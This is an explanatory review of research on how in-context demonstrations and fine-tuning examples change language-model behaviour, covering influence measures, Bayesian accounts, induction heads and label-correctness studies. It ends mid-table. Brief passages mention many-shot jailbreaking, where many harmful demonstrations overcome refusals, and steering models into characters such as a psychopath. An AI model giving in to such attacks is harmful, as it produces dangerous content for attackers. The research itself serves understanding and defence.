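# Which examples change a language model's behaviour most, and why

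## What does it mean for an example to influence a model?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine the probabilities for each prompt. Developers set the weights by training the model on large amounts of writing. Examples can change a trained model's behaviour in two ways. A user can put worked examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, or a developer can train the model further on the examples, which changes the weights. In both cases, some examples have a large effect and others almost none. Explaining this difference requires first defining the effect of a single example, which is harder than it seems.

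### The same three examples, in a prompt and in training

Suppose a user wants a model to sort film reviews and writes this prompt:

```
Label each film review as positive or negative.

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Label: positive

Review: I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Label: negative

Review: The best two hours I have spent this year.
Label: positive

Review: The plot is thin, but I left smiling.
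Label:
```

The three reviews with answers are demonstrations, also called shots or exemplars in the literature. The answer attached to each is its label. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) conveniently uses "label" for the output of any task, not only for categories. The unanswered review at the end is the query. If the user deletes the demonstrations and keeps the instruction, the prompt becomes zero-shot, and the model's answer then reflects its prior, which is what it tends to answer before it has seen any examples. In-context learning is the change in the model's answers that demonstrations produce without changing its weights. For example, the probability it gives to "positive" might rise from 60% zero-shot to 90% with the demonstrations.

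What the demonstrations alter is the model's internal state, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each position in the text on the way to a prediction. Components known as attention heads build up that state by taking weighted averages of information from earlier positions. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derived an exact expression for the output of one head:

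u = w·u′ + b

Here u′ is the head's output with the demonstrations masked out, w is the share of its attention that stays on the rest of the prompt, and b is what the head draws from the demonstrations. If a head puts 30% of its attention on the three labelled reviews, w is 0.7, so the head's output is 0.7 times the masked output plus the reviews' contribution. Earlier work suggested that the combined result is often simple. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a model can compress a set of demonstrations into a single list of numbers, which steers its answer to the query. The effect lasts for one prompt, so the prompt for the next review must include the demonstrations again.

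Now take the same three reviews as training examples. The training program feeds in the review about the watch and reads off the probability that the model gives to the correct label, "negative". If that probability is 40%, the error on this example, usually the negative logarithm of the probability, is 0.92. The program then computes a gradient: the direction and size of the weight change that would most quickly alter a given quantity, here the error. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to the next review. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, writes the simplest version of this as

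θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − ∇ℓᵢ(θᵢ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights, ℓᵢ for the error on example i and ∇ for the gradient. (Working programs also multiply the gradient by a small step size.) In this version the three reviews never sit side by side as they do in the prompt. Each one meets weights that the previous ones have already changed. The new weights then stay in force for every later prompt, including prompts that have nothing to do with films.

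Fine-tuning is further training of this kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an input with the desired answer and raises the probability of that answer. Preference optimisation gives it an input with two answers, one marked as better by a human or an automated judge, and raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. Developers use both methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

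Putting examples in the prompt and training on them can have similar effects on a model's behaviour. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave a small model 16 examples of each of six simple tasks, such as turning a word into its opposite or a country into its capital. Without demonstrations or an instruction naming the task, the model scored 0.3%, usually because it copied the input. With the 16 examples in the prompt, it scored 89.3%. When the model was instead fine-tuned on the same examples and tested without demonstrations in the prompt, it scored 86.5% with all the weights trained and 87.9% with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The fine-tuned models produced the same output as the prompted model on 81 to 83% of test items.

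But the match broke down when Skianis and Likas switched to a question-and-answer wording. The model with demonstrations still scored 89%, while a version fine-tuned in a single weight matrix fell from 88% to 48%. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports a related difference. In controlled tests on made-up knowledge, models often generalised more flexibly from information in the prompt than from the same information when they had trained on it. So a finding about demonstrations is only a reasonable first guess about training examples.

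### Moving a model and improving it

In this literature, an "influential" example can mean one that changes the model's behaviour in any direction, or one that makes its answers better. An example can easily change the model's behaviour without improving its answers.

Measuring influence in the moving sense only requires comparing probabilities. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) scores part of a prompt by how much the log probability of the model's actual response falls when that part is removed. Suppose the model wrongly calls the smiling review negative with a probability of 80%, and the probability would have been 40% without the demonstration about the watch. The score is the natural logarithm of 80/40, about 0.69. By this measure the demonstration was highly influential, even though it helped cause a mistake.

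Log-odds are often the better scale for such shifts. The log-odds of a behaviour is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it occurs to the probability that it doesn't. Going from 60% to 90% "positive" raises the log-odds from 0.41 to 2.20, a shift of 1.79. Going from 0.1% to 1% is a larger shift, 2.31, although the probability rises by less than one percentage point. This matters for rare behaviours, because an example that makes a dangerous answer ten times as likely has a substantial effect even if the answer remains rare.

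Influence in the sense of improvement also requires a standard of good behaviour, such as a set of test questions with right answers. The same change in a model's behaviour can be better or worse depending on the standard. For example, a demonstration that gets a model to write malware is useful to an attacker but harmful to the developer.

Averages over a test set can also hide an example's influence. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) distinguishes data attribution, which records the effect of each training example on each test item, from data valuation, which reduces those effects to one number for overall performance. Suppose a demonstration raises accuracy on sarcastic reviews by ten points and lowers it on plain ones by ten. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the demonstration's value is zero, but removing it would change many of the model's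 answers.

### Leaving one example out

The usual way to measure improvement is to remove one example and see what happens. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the utility of a demonstration in this way:

utility = error without the example − error with it

A positive leave-one-out utility means that the example helped. Suppose a model prompted with eight demonstrations misclassifies 40 of 200 test reviews, an error of 20%. With one demonstration deleted, it misclassifies 34, or 17%. The utility of that demonstration is 17 − 20 = −3 percentage points, so it did harm. Its label may still have been accurate, since Qiu and colleagues found that correct demonstrations can have negative utility. The difference is also only six reviews, and utilities measured on small test sets are unreliable.

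The same subtraction works for training data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, write it as V(D) − V(D − {i}), where V(D) is the performance of a model trained on the data set D and i is the example removed. They stress that the result depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the data, as well as on the example itself.

Prompts and training differ most in how much computation it takes to measure an example's influence. By Liu and colleagues' count, scoring the parts of one prompt takes one run of the model on the full text and one more for each part removed. A prompt with 32 demonstrations therefore needs 33 runs per test question, or 6,600 for 200 questions, which is tedious but feasible. Liu and colleagues cut the work more than 300-fold in some settings by reusing earlier computation, scoring whole paragraphs before sentences and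 using a smaller model in place of a large one. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of runs for a given accuracy need not grow with the length of the prompt, provided that the model's output changes smoothly enough as parts of the prompt fade out. Their experiments on a small model were consistent with that condition.

For training examples, each removal means training the model again, so a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples requires 10,000 further runs. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls the exact calculation infeasible for large language models, which is why researchers use gradients to compute estimates called influence scores. Another method is to test a training example as if it were a demonstration. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) places each candidate in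 a prompt and measures how much it reduces the model's difficulty with other items. Candidates that make those items harder get a negative score. This takes much less compute than retraining, but it assumes that an example that helps in the prompt will also help when the model is trained on it.

### Why the number can mislead

Two training runs on identical data give two different models, because training starts from random settings and shuffles the data. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, then swapped the order of just two images and trained it again. Standard estimates gave one of those images a high influence when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Panda and colleagues argue for asking whether deleting an example changes the result by more than the randomness of training would.

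Even an average over many runs hides how much an example's effect varies between them. Panda and colleagues compare two bad examples. Deleting the first raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while deleting the second raises it by a full point, but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a developer who trains once should delete the first, and one who trains many times and keeps the best model should delete the second. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat influence as a change in the whole distribution of outcomes across runs.

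Redundancy is a deeper problem because repeating the measurement doesn't fix it. Suppose two nearly identical demonstrations both show the model how to handle sarcasm. The error is 17% with either or both in the prompt, and 25% with neither. Removing just one changes nothing, so each has a utility of zero. Someone who relied on those values and deleted both would raise the error by eight percentage points.

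Brajovic and colleagues built a small case of this kind with eight training points in four clusters of three, two, two and one. Removing any whole cluster made the model misclassify the matching test points, but leave-one-out gave a value above zero only to the point in a cluster by itself. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) describe an idealised model where every point has at least one interchangeable partner, and leave-one-out utility is exactly zero for all the data. Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. If two examples help only when both are present, removing either one loses the entire gain, so leave-one-out credits each with the full amount.

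How often this matters depends on the material. In Liu and colleagues' tests on question answering, the sum of the scores of a paragraph's sentences closely matched the score of the whole paragraph, with a correlation of 0.97. Sentences in a paragraph seldom repeat one another, but demonstrations of a single task, or thousands of refusals in a safety training set, probably do so much more. Gunn notes that the influence of a group of training examples does not always equal the sum of its members' influences, and that the approximation may break down when many closely related examples are removed at once.

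One remedy is to average over many different sets of other examples. Ghorbani and Zou's method, Data Shapley, adds the examples in random order, records how much each improves performance when it is added, and averages over many orders. In the sarcasm case, whichever twin is added first is credited with eight points and the other with none, so each averages four. Ghorbani and Zou tested the method by planting wrong labels in three data sets and inspecting the lowest-valued examples first. With Data Shapley values, they found the errors early in all three. Leave-one-out values worked reasonably well in one data set and about as badly as random inspection in the other two. The models tested were small classifiers of emails and images, not language models.

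The same idea is practical for prompts, since each trial requires only a run of the model. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, drew many random sets of demonstrations and scored each example by the average accuracy of the prompts that contained it minus the average accuracy of those that did not. On one model, prompts built from the highest-scoring examples outperformed prompts built from the lowest-scoring ones by up to 16.3%.

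Averaging still leaves one number per example, and Bai and Zhi argue that no single number can be enough. They define the value of an example i relative to a set S that is already in place:

gᵢ(S) = R(S) − R(S ∪ {i})

where R is the error. For one of the sarcasm twins this is eight points when the other is absent and zero when it is present. The Shapley value of four is right on average and wrong in both situations. Brajovic and colleagues show what that costs in their clustered data. Points in the largest cluster share its credit three ways and so look cheapest, and a procedure that discards the cheapest points first throws out all three, after which the model fails on everything that cluster covered.

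## Why would one example count for more than another?

An example's value depends on what else is in the prompt, as the two interchangeable sarcasm demonstrations showed. One influential theory explains this by treating in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which means updating probabilities as evidence comes in. According to the theory, a demonstration has a large effect when it fits one explanation of the prompt much better than the others, and no effect when it fits them all equally well.

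### Two explanations of the same prompt

The labels in the film-review prompt run positive, negative, positive. They might follow the reviewers' opinions, or they might alternate. The label for the unanswered review, "The plot is thin, but I left smiling", should be "positive" if labels follow opinions and "negative" if they alternate.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each demonstration should shift the balance:

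new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(P₁ / P₂)

Here P₁ is the probability of the demonstration's label if labels follow opinions, and P₂ is its probability if they alternate. The last term, the log-likelihood ratio, is the demonstration's evidence. Suppose each explanation gives a probability of 95% to the label it predicts, to allow for occasional slips. Both explanations predict all three labels correctly, so P₁ and P₂ are both 95% for each demonstration. Their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the three demonstrations don't favour either explanation.

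The fourth demonstration we add is a glowing review labelled "positive". That label has a probability of 95% if labels follow opinions but only 5% if they alternate. The ratio is 19, and the evidence is 2.94. If the two explanations started out equally likely, the opinion explanation now has a probability of 95%. The model averages the explanations' predictions, weighted by their probabilities, so the probability of "positive" for the query rises from 50% to about 90%.

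All four labels are accurate, but only the last one makes a difference here. Other labels would matter if the alternative explanations were different. For example, the bored review of the watch, labelled "negative", would be strong evidence against the explanation that every label is "positive".

The theory is only that a model's probabilities change roughly as they would if it weighed explanations in this way. Researchers can test this, and it could be true even if the model doesn't contain a list of explanations.

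### How many demonstrations it takes

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the theory into a formula and fitted it to language models. In their main experiments, the competing explanations were that the model should answer as it normally does or as a particular character, such as a psychopath. The formula gives the log-odds of answering in character:

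log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

N is the number of demonstrations of the character's answers. The constant b is the prior, meaning the log-odds with no demonstrations. γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of each further demonstration shrinks.

The term am represents the effect of activation steering, which changes the model's internal state directly. Researchers average the internal state over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, then add m times the difference between the averages to the internal state while the model runs. The constant a measures how strongly the log-odds respond to m.

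Take b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The log-odds are then −4 plus the square root of N:

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of answering in character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

The crossover point, where the character becomes the more likely explanation, comes where the log-odds are zero. Without steering, this happens at

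N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

which is 4² = 16 in this case. Doubling γ cuts it to 2² = 4. Demonstrations that are twice as informative therefore reduce the number needed by three quarters, because they also avoid the long stretch in which each new demonstration adds little. With no diminishing returns (α = 0), doubling γ would only halve the number. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers the crossover from 16 to 9.

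Bayes' rule alone doesn't produce diminishing returns. If the demonstrations are independent and the explanations make fixed predictions, each demonstration adds its full log-likelihood ratio however many came before, and the log-odds rise in a straight line. Bigelow and colleagues added the exponent to match what models do, using a derivation from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). The derivation starts from the observation that a model predicts later demonstrations better than earlier ones. A demonstration that the model could already predict brings little new evidence. If the avoidable error on the nth demonstration falls as A/n^α, the total over N demonstrations is roughly γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α).

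In the worked case, the first demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds of answering in character, and the sixteenth adds only 0.13. But the sixteenth raises the probability slightly more, from 46.8% to 50%, compared with 1.8% to 4.7% for the first. A late demonstration can look influential merely because the model was already close to 50%.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five characters, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. Each character had 1,000 questions about whether the model would make a given statement. Half of the in-character answers were "yes" and half "no", so a model could not succeed by always agreeing. The prompts held up to 128 demonstrations, and the three main models had 7 to 9 billion weights. On data not used to fit the formula, its predictions for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For the crossover points,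 the correlation was 0.97 for both Llama and Google's Gemma-2-9B, but 0.91 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B.

The formula also worked for a model with 70 billion weights, which began to answer in character after only a few demonstrations. It fit less well, with a correlation of 0.87, for traits that models already tended to show, such as an interest in science. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that it could help predict when many-shot jailbreaking, which uses many harmful demonstrations to overcome refusals, will succeed. However, the held-out data came from the same characters at other steering strengths, so the test doesn't show that anyone could work out the constants for a new character in advance.

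The formula does little to identify the strongest demonstration, because it gives equal weight to every demonstration that fits the character, whether the statement is "I'll do whatever it takes" or something almost anyone would endorse. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted it to results averaged over 100 random sets of demonstrations at each prompt length, which obscures differences between individual demonstrations. They do suggest that one character, the narcissist, needed more demonstrations because its examples gave a weaker signal, but γ measures that weakness only for the set as a whole.

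### Demonstrations that tell explanations apart

In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used a setting where they could calculate exactly how much evidence each demonstration gives about a hidden task. The task is addition, subtraction or multiplication, with arithmetic that wraps around from 16 to 0. Each demonstration shows two numbers from 0 to 16 and the result. The demonstration (0, 0) → 0 fits all three tasks, so it gives no evidence no matter how often it appears. For (2, 5), the three tasks give 7, 14 and 10, so one demonstration can identify the task.

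The results contain some noise. The right answer appears 95% of the time, and each of the 16 wrong answers has a probability of about 0.3%. When (2, 5) → 7 appears, addition explains it 304 times as well as subtraction does, which is evidence of 5.72. Occasional wrong answers bring the average down to 5.41. If only some of the demonstrations identify the task, the average evidence per demonstration is

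5.41 × the share of identifying demonstrations

Tong and colleagues call this the evidence rate. When the share is one quarter, the rate is 1.35, so a prompt needs four times as many demonstrations to provide the same amount of evidence on average.

Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, followed the same ranking when Tong and colleagues trained them on these tasks. With four demonstrations, their error was 18% if all of them identified the task and 56% if each had a one-in-four chance of doing so. The networks used the demonstrations much less efficiently than Bayes' rule, though. With 16 demonstrations at the one-in-four rate, Bayes' rule left about 1% of the probability on the wrong tasks, while the networks' error was still 29%.

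Language models showed a similar difference on less artificial material. Tong and colleagues asked two Qwen models to complete pairs such as a country and a sport, using demonstrations that either suggested one rule or fitted several. With eight demonstrations, the larger model scored 60% when they suggested one rule and 20% when they were ambiguous. It had scored 27% with only two ambiguous demonstrations, so adding more didn't help. On a second task, which paired companies with people, demonstrations that suggested one rule again did better, but the gap didn't widen as the number of demonstrations grew. Each pool contained only ten pairs, so some other difference between the pairs may account for part of the advantage.

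A likelihood ratio also matters at the last step, when the model answers the query. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to decide which of two groups a new point came from, given labelled points from both. The best rule compares how likely the point is under each group. Suppose both groups are centred on zero, with a typical spread of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. In one dimension, a point at 3 has a log-likelihood ratio of 2.68 in favour of the wider group, while a point at 1.36 is about equally likely under both.

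When the groups differed in their spread, the trained model classified 83.0% of new points correctly, compared with 84.0% for the ideal rule. When they differed in their centres, the figures were 78.3% and 84.6%. Some shortfall was unavoidable, because the ideal rule used the true centres and spreads, while the model had to estimate them from the labelled points. In the second task, shuffling the labels among the same points, so that they no longer showed which group each point belonged to, cut the model's accuracy from 78.3% to 49.6%, no better than guessing.

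Chaudhry and Gadkari also checked whether the model was averaging the labels of nearby points, and found that its outputs matched that method poorly. But the model had not fully learned the ideal rule either. When they moved the groups much further from zero than in training, the correlation between the model's output and the true log-likelihood ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57. These were tiny networks trained on artificial data, so the results show that a transformer can approximate a likelihood-ratio test, but not that large language models usually do.

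### Surprise

In ordinary language tasks, nobody knows the full set of competing explanations, so researchers cannot calculate the evidence exactly, but they can use surprise as a practical substitute. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) defines surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a demonstration's label just before reading it. A label given a probability of 90% has a surprise of 0.11, and one given 10% has a surprise of 2.30.

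Tan and colleagues inserted new demonstrations one at a time into a fixed set and estimated how much the model then favoured each label in general. They used four two-label tasks, such as spotting paraphrases or machine-written text. Among demonstrations with the same label, the more surprising ones moved the model further towards that label. The relation was less consistent between demonstrations with different labels, because the model also tended to move away from whichever label it had just seen. They then used surprise to correct the predictions of two Qwen models, which raised the models' average accuracy on eight data sets by 4.6 and 3.5 percentage points.

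However, an example's strength as evidence is the difference between how surprising it is under one explanation and how surprising it is under the other. A film review labelled "banana" would be very surprising whether labels follow opinions or alternate, so it would not help to choose between those two explanations. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between surprise and the size of the shift is not formally guaranteed.

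A similar effect appears in grammar. English allows both "The girl gave the boy the ball" and "The girl gave the ball to the boy". People who have just heard or read one form are more likely to use it, especially if the verb rarely takes that form. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found that language models also respond more strongly to less expected examples.

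In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) tested whether a model still responds more to unexpected examples when a compressed summary replaces them. They averaged the model's internal states over sentences of one form and added the result to the model as it processed a new sentence without the examples. The summary pushed the model towards the right form. It also contained a signal of how unexpected the original sentences had been, but this signal did not make the shift larger. The single list of numbers that Hendel and colleagues extracted from demonstrations may likewise convey the task but not everything that makes one demonstration stronger than another.

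### What the model already has to go on

A demonstration also adds less when the instruction already specifies the task. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measure a description's value as the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error by the same amount. They calculate this for a task where the answer is a weighted sum of several input numbers and the weights are unknown. If a reliable description gives each of the d weights with precision c (one divided by the variance of its error), it is initially worth about c + d + 1 demonstrations, or about 106 for five weights and a precision of 100.

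If there is a 10% chance that the description concerns some other task, it is worth only 4.7 demonstrations at first, however precise it is. After 100 demonstrations it is worth 83.5, because the demonstrations have shown whether it applies. A reliable description of only three of the five weights also becomes more useful, rising from 3.2 demonstrations to 44. So a demonstration can make other information in the prompt more valuable as well as duplicate it.

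Nguyen and colleagues told language models in the prompt how precise and reliable each description was. When the models answered without reasoning first, they all relied far too little on very precise descriptions. With reasoning switched on, most came close to the Bayesian calculation.

How much repetition matters may depend on a model's training data. Tong and colleagues tested this with repeated instructions. Every demonstration was the uninformative (0, 0) → 0, so the models could learn the task only from the instructions. They trained small transformers on prompts with several independently chosen instructions, each copied a number of times. The number of different instructions in a prompt affected these models' answers, but the number of copies had no detectable effect. For transformers trained only on copies of a single instruction, adding different instructions had no detectable effect.

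### Copying instead of inference

The main alternative to the Bayesian account is that the model copies patterns from earlier in the prompt, without inferring an explanation for them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this copying to two kinds of attention head working together. Suppose a prompt contains "apple bird" and later "apple" again. At the position of "bird", a previous-token head has recorded that the word before it was "apple". When "apple" appears again, an induction head uses that record to attend to "bird" and raises its probability as the next word.

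The two accounts differ on what makes a demonstration strong. If the model is copying, a demonstration should matter most when its wording matches the query and its answer can be reused. Whether the demonstration rules out another explanation should make no difference.

Much of the dispute concerns an experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid, took a long random walk between neighbouring words, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting sequence. After about 1,000 words, the model gave roughly 90% of its probability to neighbours of the current word. Its internal states for the 16 words also came to form a grid. Park and colleagues concluded that the model had inferred the layout and was using it to predict the next word.

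Arditi offered a simpler explanation in ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so the model can continue it correctly by repeating any earlier pair. Switching off the four attention heads strongest at induction, out of the model's 1,024, cut its accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.60, and switching off the top 32 cut it to 0.40. Switching off 32 random heads only lowered it to about 0.85. Arditi also produced the grid pattern without a language model, by giving each word a random list of numbers and adding to it the average of its neighbours' lists. Previous-token heads do something similar when they mix information from one word into the next. But Arditi notes that those heads are active from the beginning, so it is unclear why the grid appears so late. Even with the top induction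 heads switched off, accuracy still improved as the walk went on.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested the two accounts by mixing walks on a grid with walks on a ring. When half the text came from each, the model's internal states contained both layouts in separate directions, whereas they would expect simple copying to blend them. The model also needed more text to commit to the grid, which has 24 links, than to the ring, which has 16. They read this as a bias against complicated explanations, although a copying mechanism would presumably also need more text to encounter 24 links.

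Kowalyshyn and colleagues then transplanted the internal state of a model that had read one walk into a model that had read the other. The second model switched its preference almost completely and began to favour links that had never appeared in its prompt. This is weaker evidence for inference than it seems, because at that late stage of processing the transplanted state already contained a prediction of the next word, which copying in the first model could have produced. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate in parallel.

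A more direct test is to stop rewarding copying during training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. For one model, they ignored errors on every word that an induction head could have predicted, which was nearly a third of the text. That model was 66% less accurate than the other at repeating random sequences, but it learned to do tasks whose answers are not in the query, such as naming a country's capital, at about the same point in training.

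When none of the demonstrations contained the answer to the query, the modified model was more accurate than the ordinary model on 26 of 28 tasks. Allowing the answer to appear changed the ordinary model's accuracy by 4.7% on average, compared with 0.8% for the modified model. So some demonstrations help an ordinary model because they contain the answer, but in-context learning doesn't depend on this.

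In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which copying and following a rule give different answers. The prompt assigns invented endings to four words: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three examples that combine them, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the endings from the closest example will answer "wug-or-um".

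Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three fell in between. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred. Pythia-12B copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, followed the rule. Yang and colleagues also blocked the models' access to parts of the prompt. In the copying models, blocking the ending in the closest demonstration affected the answer more than blocking the word "many" in the question. The reverse was true in the other models. The same demonstration can therefore have a large effect on one model's answer and very little on another's.

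The balance also changes during training. In OLMo-2-7B, a model whose intermediate versions are public, the word in the question came to count for more than the closest demonstration at some point between 336 and 630 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. The model's accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion. Suppressing copying was not enough to speed this up. When Yang and colleagues penalised a smaller model for attending to the ending it would otherwise copy, it still never produced the correct form. A model did learn to produce it when trained on documents that defined endings and then asked for new combinations.

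## Do the answers in the examples have to be right?

The film-review prompt used only correct labels, but in 2022 Min and colleagues reported that random labels worked almost as well. This is unexpected if a model learns a task from its demonstrations, because wrong labels should then teach it the wrong task. Later experiments showed that the result depends on how the labels are wrong, how many demonstrations there are and how the model was trained.

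### The random-label experiment

Min and colleagues tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, the largest being OpenAI's GPT-3. They ran each model in two ways and so count 12 models. The direct method measures how probable each label is given the input. The channel method measures how probable the input is given each label. For example, it would compare how likely "A warm, funny film" is to follow "positive" and "negative". They used 16 classification data sets and 10 multiple-choice ones, but ran the two largest models on only six of the 26.

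Each prompt held 16 demonstrations, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the task's possible answers. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In further tests on two models, Min and colleagues made every label wrong. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

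To find out what the demonstrations contributed, Min and colleagues changed other parts of them one at a time. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an outside source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method, in which the model never has to produce a label. When they broke up the format by listing only inputs or only labels, the demonstrations helped little or not at all.

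The most extreme result came from MetaICL, a model with extra training on prompts full of demonstrations. In classification, it kept 95% of the benefit of demonstrations when they were random sentences with random labels. Min and colleagues concluded that models learn how to do such tasks during their original training, and that demonstrations mainly indicate which task to do. They also warned that results on individual data sets could differ greatly from the average. On one set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

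The evidence calculation from the film reviews helps to explain why random labels might do so little harm. In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are right by chance. If eight of 16 are right, each right label adds 2.94 to the evidence that labels follow opinions, and each wrong label adds 2.94 to the evidence that they are reversed. These cancel out, so the result depends on the prior, which strongly favours the ordinary meaning of the labels.

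A third explanation is that the labels are random, which gives each one a probability of 50%. The evidence for this over the ordinary explanation is 3.3 after four demonstrations, two of them wrong, and 13.3 after 16, eight of them wrong. A model that gave this explanation some weight would become less confident as random labels accumulated. Its most likely answer could still stay the same, in which case counting right answers would not reveal the change.

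### When correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment on 17 classification data sets and measured how accuracy changed with the share of correct labels. They fitted a straight line:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × share of labels that are correct

The slope β₁ is the sensitivity. It averaged 0.309 in the paper's set-up, so changing the example answers from all correct to all wrong lowered the score by about 31 points on average. The slope was 0.815 on one hate-speech data set and slightly negative on a few others.

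They also calculated what share of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

If a model scores 80% with correct labels, 70% with random ones and 60% zero-shot, the ratio is 0.5. Half of the 20-point gain over zero-shot depends on the labels being correct, and the other half remains when they are random.

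Several choices in the earlier experiment had made the effect of wrong labels look small. The channel method is less sensitive to wrong labels than the direct method, and averaging over data sets hid large losses on some of them. Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity was lowest on tasks where the models did little better than guessing even with correct labels. Wrong labels cannot do much damage on such tasks, so including them lowers the average effect. Labels mattered more as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 16, and less when the prompt described the task in detail.

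The extreme hate-speech result is partly due to label frequency. When one label is much more common than the other in the data, making labels wrong also changes how often each appears, and models tend to repeat common labels. Yoo and colleagues therefore tested several unbalanced data sets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. Average sensitivity was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights.

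Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities that models from Meta's LLaMA and the Falcon families gave to answers on nine tasks, with as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold. The largest model, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights, gave lower probabilities to the right answers on all nine tasks when the demonstrations had random labels. On SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the average difference in log probability was 0.51, which means the right answer was typically about 1.7 times as probable when the demonstrations had correct labels as when they had random ones.

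On the same data, only the largest Falcon model lost much accuracy, but all the Falcon models gave worse probabilities. Their predictions also became less certain, as we would expect from the calculation with three explanations. Kossen and colleagues argue that Min and colleagues missed much of the effect because they measured only accuracy and used at most 16 demonstrations. Only one of Min and colleagues' models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models reacted more strongly to random labels.

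Kossen and colleagues also devised a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who had written each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing, which they could do only by learning from the labels. The tiny transformers that Chaudhry and Gadkari trained from scratch also depended on the labels, and did no better than guessing when the labels were shuffled. So how much a model needs correct labels depends largely on how much it already knows about the task. Even so, Qiu and colleagues found that some accurate demonstrations make performance worse.

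### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn something that contradicts its prior, because they follow no consistent rule that it could learn instead. Flipped labels are a better test. Positive reviews are labelled "negative" and vice versa, which is a clear rule that conflicts with the ordinary meaning of the words. Meaningless labels, such as "foo" for positive reviews and "bar" for negative ones, also follow a clear rule, but the model has no prior association between either word and the reviews.

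Suppose a model classifies 90% of reviews correctly when the demonstrations have correct labels. The table shows how it should score in two extreme cases. With flipped labels, the true label still counts as the right answer. With meaningless symbols as labels, the right answer is the symbol that stands for the true label.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Score if the model relies only on its prior | Score if it relies only on the demonstrations |
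|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
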